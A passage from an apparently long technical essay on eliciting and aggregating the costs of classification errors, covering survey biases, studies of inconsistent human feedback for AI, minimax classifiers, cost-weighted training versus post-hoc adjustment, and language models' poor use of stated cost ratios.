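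Smaller numbers, again with intermediate errors, may help, but only if people judge ten mix-ups more accurately than 1,000. The designer can check this by asking the same person about several quantities. It may also help to give people something to compare the number with, such as how many pictures the app refuses to label for a typical user each year. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009), a review, mentions an experiment by Yeung and Soman in which people took more account of a quantity's range when the quantity was easier to evaluate. This evidence is only indirect, because the experiment was about the weights of attributes.

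### Ranges and splits

The swing weight for each kind of harm should depend on the worst harm of that kind on the list. If the worst expense falls from a $2,000 plane ticket to a $50 taxi fare, the weight for expense should fall by a factor of 40. If the weight stays the same, each dollar counts 40 times as much as before.

People usually adjust their weights too little when an attribute's range changes. Researchers measure this with an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully. Monat's review gives an average of 0.34 in each of two studies. In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995), the index was 0.12 when people simply rated importance, 0.62 with swing weights, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people traded one attribute against another.

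Even an index of 0.62 can be too low. In Monat's example, a buyer who cares mostly about price is choosing between three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The most expensive car is the best in every other respect and should win easily. With unadjusted weights, it scores 3.0 and the cheapest scores 7.0. With Monat's weights for an index of 0.62, the cheapest still wins, by about 5.1 to 4.9.

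Monat proposes setting the ends of each scale at the extremes the respondent can imagine, regardless of which errors are listed. A danger scale would always run from no harm to a death, even if no listed error could kill anyone. The scale then stays the same when the designer adds or removes errors, so the weights can too. The evidence for this approach is mixed. Von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993) found that weights based on an intuitive range were no better than the others. Fischer defended narrower scales because small differences can be hard to see on a wide one, which would be a problem for the mildest labelling errors. Asking respondents to trade one attribute against another has produced the best results so far.

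People also give an attribute more weight when the designer divides it into more parts. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) had people weigh three objectives, described with three, four, five or six attributes in total. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. If a designer splits insult into racist insults, sexist insults and remarks about appearance, but keeps danger as one category, people will probably assign higher costs to insulting errors relative to dangerous ones.

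Jacobi and Hobbs's *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) explains this by supposing that people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. A simple version of the idea shows how a designer could correct the bias. Suppose a person's true weight for insult is 15 percent and each stated weight is halfway between the true weight and an equal share:

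- With danger, insult and expense as the three attributes, the equal share is 33 percent and the person gives insult 24 percent.
- With insult split into three of five attributes, its equal share is 60 percent and the person gives it 37.5 percent in total.

The equal share rose by 26.7 points and the stated weight by 13.3, so the equal share makes up half of the stated weight. Removing it recovers the 15 percent. This correction requires asking people for the weights twice, with a different list each time.

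The same mechanism makes weights too similar even without a split. In the earlier example, danger had 500 times the weight of correction. A respondent who starts from equal weights will not move them that far apart, so the mildest errors will get too much weight compared with the worst.

Training helps some people avoid the splitting bias. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested instruction and training on students and local residents who weighed the effects of regulating a lake and river. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. A photo app's users are more like the residents, so it is safer to divide every attribute into the same number of parts.

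Researchers disagree about whether splitting an attribute always raises its weight. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, splitting could either raise or lower the weight. People's answers mainly reflected their ranking of the attributes and only partly how much more one mattered than another. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, note that averages over a large group tend towards equal weights and don't describe any individual. A designer should therefore estimate the correction for each person rather than apply one figure to everybody.

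### Starting points

People often stay too close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, asked people to imagine renting an apartment for between €700 and €1,500 a month. They had to name a rent such that a cut from €1,500 to that rent would be worth as much to them as a further cut to €700. One group first considered €860 and €1,020, and another first considered €1,340 and €1,180. Their average answers were 0.42 and 0.49 respectively on a scale from 0 (€700) to 1 (€1,500), or about €1,036 and €1,092.

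The same bias would affect the search that offers respondents different numbers of terrier mix-ups. Starting with 1,024 mix-ups would raise the elicited cost of the insult, and starting with 2 would lower it. If the effect were proportionally as large on a scale where each step multiplies the number by ten, starting at 10,000 instead of 10 would double or triple the answer.

Sun and colleagues tested two remedies on the rest of their 320 participants. Some saw a low figure followed by a high one, or the reverse, and others saw no figure. Both methods reduced the bias. A designer could ask for a number directly, or give half the respondents a low starting figure and half a high one. Practice questions also need care, because *Guidance or Misdirection?* warns that they can anchor respondents to the first values they see.

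The study also shows how hard such questions are to answer. Sun and colleagues excluded 84 of the 404 people who finished the survey for giving figures outside the permitted range or the same figure for three different questions.

### Refusal as an omission

Many people judge causing harm to be worse than failing to prevent equal harm. In 1990, the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people about vaccinating a child against a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children. Many would accept the vaccine only if it killed far fewer than 10 in 10,000. The same attitude may explain why health professionals in Rwanda stated a far higher threshold for treating tuberculosis than their own estimates of the harms implied.

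Respondents will tend to overrate the harm of wrong labels relative to refusals, because a wrong label is an action by the app and a refusal is an omission. A system that relies on their answers will then refuse too often. This matters most when a refusal can also do serious harm. If someone photographs a death cap before cooking it, an app that refuses to answer may leave that person no safer than one that gives the wrong name, but respondents may well blame the refusal less.

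To reduce the bias, a designer can describe what happens to the user ("someone eats a poisonous mushroom") and leave out what the app did. Respondents could also answer as the person harmed, as Pathfinder's pathologist did when he imagined himself as the patient. Both remedies seem sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than for the remedies for anchoring. This is also less clearly a bias than anchoring is, because some respondents will say on reflection that a company is more responsible for a false statement than for silence, and a designer has no good reason to correct that view.

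### Two studies of feedback on AI systems

Language model developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Two 2026 studies examined how far these ratings reflect what people think.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found seven pairs of similar requests, and judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in harm. There were 673 cases in which the same person had rated both requests in a pair. The ratings were strongly inconsistent in 78 of these cases, or 11.6 percent. In 47, the person rated two equivalent requests more than 30 points apart, and in 31, the person rated the less harmful request more than 15 points higher. One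 person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked at people who had rated the same exchange more than once in another dataset. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers sorted 44 repeat ratings that differed by at least 15 points by probable cause. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people forming an opinion on the spot. These shares don't show how common either cause is among all ratings, because the 44 were chosen for being inconsistent.

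The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Some of the difference in scores could be due to the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing these raters would lead to better models.

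The clearest lesson for error costs is that rewording can greatly change a person's judgment of harm. We can't infer from the study how often rewording would change a cost ratio, because a score of 80 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 40. Seven pairs of requests, which the researchers classified themselves, are also too few to give a general rate.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, asked whether doctors prefer the safer of two AI answers to medical questions. Clinicians picked the answer they preferred and also rated both for harmlessness on a five-point scale. In 4.0 percent of about 5,200 comparisons, the clinician rated the chosen answer less harmless than the rejected one. In 46.0 percent, the chosen answer's harmlessness rating was no higher than the rejected one's.

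Clinicians rated the answer they chose as safer in 54 percent of comparisons, equally safe in 42 percent and less safe in 4 percent. Most of the 46 percent in which the chosen answer was not rated safer were therefore ties. When the two ratings differed, clinicians picked the safer answer about 93 percent of the time. The same clinician gave the ratings and made the choice, so a good overall impression of an answer may have raised both its safety rating and its chance of being chosen.

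Even so, 4 percent could be a serious problem if it included the most dangerous answers, and the rate alone doesn't show whether it did. Length, clarity and completeness together also explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. A designer who wants to know about harm should therefore ask people which error does more harm, not which classifier or answer is better.

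Elhassan and colleagues also found that whether an answer was a refusal or a referral elsewhere explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. This is little evidence of how people judge refusals, because only about 1.5 percent of answers in the breakdown by question length were refusals. With so few, refusals could not have explained much of the overall pattern, whatever clinicians thought of them.

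### A checking procedure

A designer can build tests for slips and biases into the survey. In a session of 60 questions, 12 could serve as checks. The last column shows the expected results if people have no biases and make random slips 10 percent of the time.

| Check | Extra questions | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a comparison later, with the two errors in the opposite order | 4 | 18% changed answers |
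| Ask A against C after A against B and B against C | 4 | 9% circular triads |
| Include a pair with an obvious answer | 2 | Hardly any wrong answers |
| Ask for the same cost in two forms | 2 | No average difference |
| Vary the range and starting number between respondents | 0 | No average difference |

Health researchers already use some of these checks. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting* used the same question at the beginning and end of a survey. In *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, between 3 and 8 percent of students, depending on their course, chose a clinic that was plainly worse than the alternative.

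The repeated questions give the slip rate. If a share d of the answers changes, then

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If 25 percent of answers change when the question is repeated, for example, the slip rate e is about 15 percent. The designer can compare the share of triads that are circular with e(1 − e). If the share is much higher, or if circles among errors of similar severity run much more often in one direction, people are probably comparing different pairs in different ways. Someone might judge A against B by how insulting they are and B against C by how dangerous they are. Rewording the question will then help more than asking it again.

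These checks work for a whole group but not for judging one person. With four repeated questions, someone who guesses will match all four earlier answers one time in 16, while someone who slips on 10 percent of answers will change at least one answer more than half the time. With 200 respondents, the 800 repeats are enough to estimate the share of changed answers to within about 3 percentage points.

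*Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* says there is no consensus on what to do with answers that fail such tests. The Ugandan study kept its respondents because apparently irrational choices may follow a legitimate rule. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, removing inconsistent raters changed the harm scores a lot, so a designer should calculate the costs with and without inconsistent respondents and check whether any labelling decisions change.

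When people answer the same question in two forms, the forms should have opposite biases. Small probabilities and large numbers both tend to make the worst errors look too costly, so a refusal threshold and a count of refusals could agree and both be wrong. Swing weights tend to be too equal, which makes the worst errors look too mild, so the true cost is more likely to lie between a threshold answer and a swing-weight answer.

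Suppose the threshold gives a cost of 16,000 for calling a person a gorilla and the weights give 200. If refusing costs 2, the system can use the label "gorilla" under either figure when the chance that the photograph shows a person is below 0.0125 percent, and under neither when it is above 1 percent. The designer needs to resolve the disagreement only if many photographs fall between those two probabilities.

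### Whether there are stable costs to find

All these corrections assume that the respondent has a true cost in mind that a better question would reveal. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct preferences when asked for them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. On this view, the student who chose one bet and put a higher price on the other had no underlying preference for the questions to distort. The student gave two real answers, each from a different way of thinking about the bets.

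In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, participants were interviewed about kidney patients. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter. Answers about labelling errors may also change, since these errors are even less familiar than kidney transplants. Few people have considered how many mislabelled terriers would be as bad as one insulting label.

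Others think that at least some values are stable. Beattie and Baron, whose experiments Monat describes, found in five of six experiments that the range of an attribute had no effect on its weight, which most decision analysts would call a bias. Beattie and Baron concluded that people have a "true weight" for some attributes whatever the context, perhaps for moral reasons. The near-perfect consistency on kidney pairs with an obvious answer also suggests that people hold some judgments before anyone asks for them.

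A statistical reply to Slovic is that answers that change can still contain information. If a person calls one error worse in 75 percent of contexts, the designer can use this as a weak preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when people construct the preference from relevant considerations, but not when people have no opinion or when their answer depends on something irrelevant, such as the wording. A more detailed model of noise could allow for unreliable people and difficult questions, but they argue that it would still treat an answer with no opinion behind it as a weak signal about values.

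People may already have views about some parts of the cost matrix and form others only when asked. Nearly everyone will probably say, however the designer asks, that labeling a person as a gorilla is worse than mixing up two terriers. But they may have no view on whether it is 300 or 3,000 times as bad until somebody asks. In that case, a range records the person's view more accurately than a single number, and asking more questions will not necessarily narrow it.

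If people construct their costs during the survey, the designer can help them do it well. Respondents could see the same error as a threshold, as a number of refusals and in comparison with other errors, and then decide which answers to change. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's third experiment, some people kept contradictory answers even after a reminder, though nobody pointed out the contradiction before they gave their final answers. Tutorials and practice questions can also shift the preferences themselves. The designer should therefore store the exact wording of each question with the cost it produced, so that anyone reusing the matrix can check whether a different wording gives a different cost.

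## Acting on costs that are uncertain or disputed

The designer eventually stops asking questions, because the budget has run out or no remaining question is worth a respondent's time. The system still has to label photographs, using costs that the designer knows only roughly and that respondents may disagree about.

### When only the average matters

Suppose the designer thinks that c(i,j) could have any of several values. The expected cost of output j is then an average over two unknowns: what the photograph shows and how bad the error would be. If the two are independent, the average simplifies to

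expected cost of j = Σᵢ P(i) × (mean of c(i,j))

The system can therefore replace each uncertain cost with its mean and apply the usual rule, however widely the possible values spread around that mean. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir prove a similar result for a program that takes a series of actions without knowing its teacher's exact values. The best plan is the one that would be best if the average values were the true ones.

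The mean cost of an error can be far above its most likely cost. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that labeling a person "gorilla" costs 100 and a 10 percent chance that it costs 10,000. The mean is 90 + 1,000 = 1,090, and nearly all of it comes from the less likely value. If refusing to give a label costs 2, the system should use the label "gorilla" only when the chance that the subject is a person is below 0.18 percent. If the designer were sure that the error cost 100, the limit would be 2 percent.

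Very wide ranges have the same effect. If the designer's uncertainty about a cost forms a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the true cost is typically a factor of 10 above or below the median, the mean is about 14 times the median. A designer who starts from a language model's guesses and sets wide ranges around them will therefore get a system that refuses very often, unless people's answers narrow the ranges. The geometric mean is still the right way to combine several people's noisy answers about one cost, but the system should act on the ordinary mean of the values that remain plausible, weighted by their probability.

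The formula fails if the cost and the probability of the error are connected. Suppose that calling a person a gorilla costs 2,000 if the person is Black and 100 otherwise, and that 10 percent of the people in users' photographs are Black. The mean cost is 290. But if poor training data makes the system confuse Black people with gorillas more often, they might make up half of the people in the pictures where that label is a candidate. The mean cost for those pictures would then be 1,050, and the limit would fall from 0.7 to 0.2 percent.

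### Planning for the worst case

Some designers will not want to average over the possible costs of an error when one of them would be disastrous. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) write that some programs that learn by imitation optimise for the average or most likely values, while others assume that an adversary has picked the values. Brown and colleagues warn that ignoring risk completely can lead to overly aggressive and unsafe behaviour.

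In the gorilla example, a worst-case rule treats the cost of the error as if it were certain to be 10,000. To see the drawback of this caution, suppose 10,000 photographs appear to show gorillas. The chance that a photograph actually shows a person is 0.01 percent for 7,000 of them, 0.1 percent for 2,000 and 1 percent for the other 1,000.

| Cost the system uses | Refusals | Total cost if the error costs 100 | Total cost if it costs 10,000 | Average total |
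|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (likeliest) | 0 | 1,270 | 127,000 | 13,843 |
| 1,090 (mean) | 1,000 | 2,270 | 29,000 | 4,943 |
| 10,000 (worst case) | 3,000 | 6,070 | 13,000 | 6,763 |

Compared with using the mean, the worst-case rule refuses 2,000 more pictures and prevents two errors on average. The extra refusals are well worth it if each error costs 10,000, but not if it costs 100.

The worst-case rule also depends entirely on the highest cost the designer considers possible. If that cost is a million, the system refuses all 10,000 pictures, which amounts to Google's block on the label. Minimax regret is slightly less strict. If costs range from 100 to 10,000 and the only options are the label and refusal, it allows the label when the chance that a picture shows a person is below 0.04 percent, compared with 0.02 percent under the worst-case rule.

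### Averaging people who disagree

Averaging over people uses the same arithmetic as averaging over possibilities, but it also requires a common unit. If 90 percent of respondents say that an error costs 100 and 10 percent say 10,000, the mean is again 1,090. Each person's costs have an arbitrary unit, so without a common one, the respondents who happened to use the largest numbers would dominate the average.

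The designer therefore needs an anchor, an outcome to which everyone assigns the same cost. The choice of anchor can change the result. Suppose one person thinks an error is twice as bad as a refusal and another thinks it is half as bad. If the anchor is a refusal with a cost of 1, the error costs 1.25 on average, so the error is worse. If the anchor is the error with a cost of 1, a refusal costs 1.25 on average, so the refusal is worse. Boutilier (2003) points out a similar problem for a program that averages over its uncertainty about one person's utilities. The program's decisions depend on how it represents those utilities.

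The ten people who compared cancer tests for Ali and colleagues show how much this can matter. By their choices, a missed cancer was 1.8, 2.0, 6.1 (three people), 7.0 (three people) or 31.3 (two people) times as bad as a false alarm. Here are five ways to combine these ratios:

| Method | Combined ratio | Threshold for flagging a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with a false alarm costing 1 | 10.6 | 9% |
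| Geometric mean | 7.0 | 12.5% |
| Median | 6.5 | 13% |
| Mean of the ten thresholds | 5.5 | 15.5% |
| Mean, with a missed cancer costing 1 | 4.9 | 17% |

In the invented group of 16,000 patients used earlier to explain the search, moving the threshold from 9 to 17 percent would result in about 166 more missed cancers and 1,110 fewer false alarms.

Two of the ten people have most of the influence on the mean, since their ratios make up 59 percent of the total. The search also narrowed those two ratios only to between 20 and 63. As they rise across that range, the threshold from the mean falls from 10.7 to 5.6 percent, while the threshold from the median doesn't change.

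Using a false alarm as the anchor assumes that everyone finds a false alarm equally bad and that people differ only about missed cancers, while using a missed cancer assumes the reverse. We can't tell from the answers which assumption is right, because each answer is one person's comparison of two outcomes. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that a group's utilities must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the group and its members all follow expected utility theory and the group respects any preference that all members share. This supports adding up people's utilities, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights, and choosing an anchor is one way of choosing them.

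The median has a different justification. No majority would vote to replace the median threshold, 13 percent, with another, because each person's preferences among thresholds have a single peak. However, the median ignores how strongly people feel. It would be the same whether the two most worried people had given a ratio of 8 or 8,000.

Whether to average people's costs depends on why they disagree. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that several teachers' values are random variations on one underlying set of values. They show that a program can then learn behaviour close to the best according to the underlying values. The assumption may partly hold for the cancer study, whose subjects each had to imagine details that the questions left out, but it doesn't hold for people who disagree because an error would hurt only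 some of them.

### The minimax classifier

A designer can look for a classifier that no expert finds too costly, instead of averaging the experts' costs. Wang and Tang (2012), in *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs*, consider two labels and a list of cost matrices, such as one from each expert. They look for the classifier whose highest total cost across the matrices is as low as possible.

The first step is to remove any matrix whose two error costs are both no higher than those of another matrix. The expert with the higher costs will always calculate the higher total, so the other one cannot affect the result. Wang and Tang then prove that the minimax classifier must be one of two things:

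- the best classifier for a single expert
- the minimax classifier for a single pair of experts

The proof uses the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. As the threshold rises, each expert's total cost falls to a minimum and then rises again. The threshold that minimizes the highest of these totals is therefore either at one expert's minimum or where one expert's falling curve crosses another's rising curve. With ten experts, the designer has to solve at most 10 problems with one expert and 45 with two.

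In an invented example with the same 16,000 patients, expert A says that a false alarm costs 1 and a missed cancer costs 16, while expert B, using the same unit, says that each error costs 4.

| Threshold | Total cost for A | Total cost for B |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9% (best for A) | 7,529 | 28,457 |
| 20% (best for the mean costs) | 10,240 | 21,760 |
| 33.3% (minimax) | 17,778 | 17,778 |
| 50% (best for B) | 34,000 | 16,000 |

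The minimax threshold lowers B's total by about 4,000 compared with the mean costs, but it raises A's by about 7,500.

The method depends even more on the anchor than averaging does. If a false alarm costs 1 for all ten people in the cancer study, the matrix with the ratio of 31.3 eliminates the other nine, and the threshold is 3 percent. If a missed cancer costs 1 instead, the matrix with the lowest ratio eliminates the others, and the threshold is 36 percent. Wang and Tang themselves warn that rescaling the experts' matrices makes their totals impossible to compare. An expert can also control the decision by multiplying every cost by ten, so the method is safe only if the experts' figures have a real common unit, such as money or days in hospital.

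Wang and Tang describe their experiments, which cover only two labels, as preliminary. With more labels, the designer can trade off many kinds of error against each other, and the best compromise may depend on more than two experts at once.

### Whose costs count

The result also depends on whom the designer asks. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes an engineer who builds a system to advise on chest X-rays. According to the paper, the engineer's preferences could reflect those of the doctors who use the advice, the hospital that buys the system or the software company. This list omits patients, who suffer the consequences of both kinds of error.

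Doctors cannot simply stand in for patients. All three studies mentioned earlier that compared the two groups' thresholds found a significant difference. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also notes that missed cases usually seem worse than false alarms, but that perspective matters. It cites a comparison of patient representatives' and physicians' views on a brain scan used in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

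For a photo app, the candidates are the company, the users and the people in the pictures. The company is responsible for the product, but its own losses include damage to its reputation, and an insult that nobody reports does it no harm. Users lose something whenever the app refuses to label a picture, but a wrong label may insult someone else. The people in the pictures know most about the insult. However, many don't use the app and lose nothing when it refuses, so they have little reason to accept any risk.

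It seems fairest to ask each group about the harms that it bears, and this can change the result a great deal. Suppose 5 percent of respondents are Black and say that labelling a Black person "gorilla" costs 5,000, while the rest say 200. If the designer uses the median, 200, the system can apply the label when the chance that the photograph shows a Black person is below 1 percent. The limit falls to 0.45 percent with the mean, 440, and to 0.04 percent with only the Black respondents' answers. The designer still has to put the two groups' answers on one scale, so both groups need an anchor that they understand equally well, such as failing to find one of their own photographs.

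Deriving costs from votes can hide a minority's view completely. Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, propose that an error should cost more when the people who labelled the example agreed with one another. For a yes/no question, such as whether a comment is toxic, they set the cost at

cost = |ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1))|

A 10–0 vote gives a cost of 2.4 and a 6–4 vote gives 0.34, so getting the unanimous case wrong counts as seven times as bad. This makes sense if a split vote means that the case is unclear. But suppose three of ten annotators belong to the group that a comment insults, and only they recognise the insult. The vote is 3–7, so the method treats "not toxic" as the right answer and gives a fairly low cost for disagreeing with it.

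People don't have to agree on the costs of errors that only the user sees. Each user can have a separate cost matrix, as long as the system applies the costs after calculating its probabilities.

### Training with costs or adjusting afterwards

Many engineers build the costs into training instead, by penalising the network more for some mistakes than for others. Autor and colleagues tested whether this works better than adding the costs after training. They used chest X-rays and two collections of small pictures, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 categories. In each of the tests below, one category counted 99 times as much as any other.

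One network trained with these weights. Another trained without them, and the researchers then adjusted its probabilities:

adjusted probability of y = w(y) × P(y) / Σₖ w(k) × P(k)

Here w(y) is the weight of category y. The researchers scored both networks by the weighted loss, which only the first network was trained to minimise. The figures are averages over five runs, and a lower loss is better.

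| Category with the high weight | Loss, costs in training | Loss, costs afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4% | 0% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1% | 0% |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.9% |

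So the network trained with the costs did worse when scored by those same costs. The final decisions improved less than the loss did, because a better probability helps only if it changes which label the system picks. But the adjustment after training is essential. On pneumonia, training with the weights was still significantly better than ignoring the costs.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating learning how likely each category is from choosing an answer. The weights give the right incentive for choosing but can weaken the incentive to learn. With weights of 99 to 1, a network should output 92 percent if it estimates a 10 percent probability of pneumonia, and 99 percent if it estimates a 50 percent probability. These outputs are so similar that the network has little incentive to learn to tell the two cases apart.

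Suppose a network gives every patient in a group a 30 percent probability of pneumonia, and a detail in the X-rays would split the group into halves with probabilities of 10 and 50 percent. Without weights, learning to use this detail lowers the average loss by 0.10. With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, which have the same 99-to-1 ratio and average 1, it lowers the loss by only 0.008. Autor and colleagues say that raising both weights would not solve this, because engineers would have to compensate with smaller training steps.

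This effect can reverse at very low probabilities, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge. If the detail instead separates patients with a 0.1 percent probability from those with 2 percent, it lowers the loss by 0.0053 without weights and by 0.0060 with them. The thresholds for the worst labelling errors lie in this range, so weighted training might do better there. But weighted training still did worse than unweighted training on the X-rays, even though pneumonia made up only 0.3 percent of the training images.

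The experiments were also limited to one extreme ratio, and they treated all wrong answers for the same picture as equally bad, so they did not test a full cost matrix. An earlier two-category study of pneumonia alone found only small effects. The explanation is about incentives, and the experiments did not directly observe what the networks had learned.

### Evidence from other studies

Earlier researchers mostly thought that the choice made little difference. Autor and colleagues cite Charles Elkan, who conjectured in 2001 that adding costs to training might not significantly affect performance, and Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded from a 2022 comparison that whether a system takes costs into account matters more than the stage at which it does so. In the skin-cancer study described earlier, neither training on a reward table nor applying thresholds afterwards was always better.

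Kang and Mussmann tried several ways of training with costs, including giving costly examples more weight, showing them to the model more often and training only on the costliest ones. The benefits were inconsistent across tasks involving toxic comments, injured turkeys, blood pressure and wild plants. One possible reason they cite is Byrd and Lipton's 2019 finding that weights gradually lose their effect in large networks that can separate the training examples perfectly.

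Theory suggests that whether to train with the costs or add them afterwards depends on how good the model is. Wan and colleagues point out that labelling with a cost matrix is a case of a more general problem, in which a program predicts some quantities and then picks the lowest-cost plan. For such problems, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) proves that predicting first and optimising afterwards is better if the model can represent the truth and has enough data. If the model cannot represent the truth, training directly for good decisions can be better. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, but find that predicting first can still be better when the model is only slightly wrong. A large image network can represent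 almost anything, which favours adding costs afterwards, but it may have too little data about rare confusions.

A small simulation shows the same pattern for a model that serves users with different costs. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, trained a simple model in four ways and measured the average regret of the worst-served group of users. When the model had the right form, ordinary training without costs gave the lowest regret by this measure. When it had the wrong form, the three alternatives each did about 4 percent better than ordinary training. One of the three also ignored the users' costs, so the improvement did not depend on knowing them.

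### Revising costs without retraining

The practical reasons for adding costs after training are stronger than the accuracy reasons. If a new survey shows that an insult is twice as bad as the designer thought, the designer can change one number in the cost matrix. A network trained with the old costs needs retraining, or at least a correction to its outputs. Autor and colleagues give a formula that recovers the probabilities from such a network's outputs, as long as the utility matrix used in training is invertible. For simple weights, the formula divides each output by its weight and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, if pneumonia was weighted 99 to 1, an output of 92 percent for pneumonia returns to the original probability of 10 percent.

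Applying costs to a system's probabilities works properly only if the probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the pictures that the system gives a 1 percent chance of showing a person, about 1 percent should show one. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) studies a measure of how much miscalibration harms decisions. The measure is how much a decision-maker could gain by first correcting the probabilities, using only a limited family of corrections, such as those that keep the probabilities in the same order.

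A designer can fit a correction of this kind on labelled pictures that the network has not trained on. This takes a lot of data for the worst errors. If the network gives each of 10,000 pictures a 0.2 percent chance of showing a person, about 20 should show one, but chance alone could easily make it 11 or 29. The designer could not tell from this test whether the true probability was 0.15 or 0.25 percent.

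### Telling a language model the costs

With a language model, the designer can write the costs into the instructions. Liu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on four open-weight models: Qwen-2.5 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion. Each model used descriptions of 768 patients to classify their risk of diabetes as high or low. In the instructions, the researchers stated how many times as bad a missed case was as a false alarm, or the reverse, with ratios of up to 20 to 1.

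A model that understands the costs should lean further towards "high" when missed cases become more costly and further towards "low" when false alarms do. Liu and colleagues compared ratios of 2 and 20 in both directions, using three wordings with the same meaning. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted correctly both times. These were the two larger models with the original wording:

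| Model | Patients shifted correctly when missed cases became costlier | Patients shifted correctly when false alarms became costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.4% | 85.8% |

Both models failed with the other two wordings. For example, when the instructions called a missed diagnosis "[X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert", a higher X moved the larger Qwen model towards "low". In many of the other combinations, the model shifted in the same direction whichever error was described as more serious, as if it were responding to the large number but not to what the number referred to.

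The models had both pieces of information they needed but did not reliably combine them when they answered. Liu and colleagues could determine from the models' internal activity which error the models had been told was worse, and the models could rank patients by risk about as well as conventional classifiers do.

A model that is told nothing about costs still makes a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, and its users accept that trade-off, usually without knowing what it is. Without any instruction about costs, all four models leaned towards "high". The larger Llama model flagged 93 percent of the patients who had diabetes or would develop it, and 53 percent of those who would not. For the smaller Qwen model, the figures were 98 and 72 percent.

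These results may not apply to the best current models. All four models date from 2024 and answered without reasoning first. The study also used a single dataset and checked only the direction and order of the shifts, so the shifts may have been the wrong size even in the two successful combinations. A designer can repeat the test on a newer model by varying the ratio, swapping the two errors and rewording the instruction. Until a model passes, it is safer to ask it only for probabilities, check them against known outcomes and let an ordinary program apply the costs.
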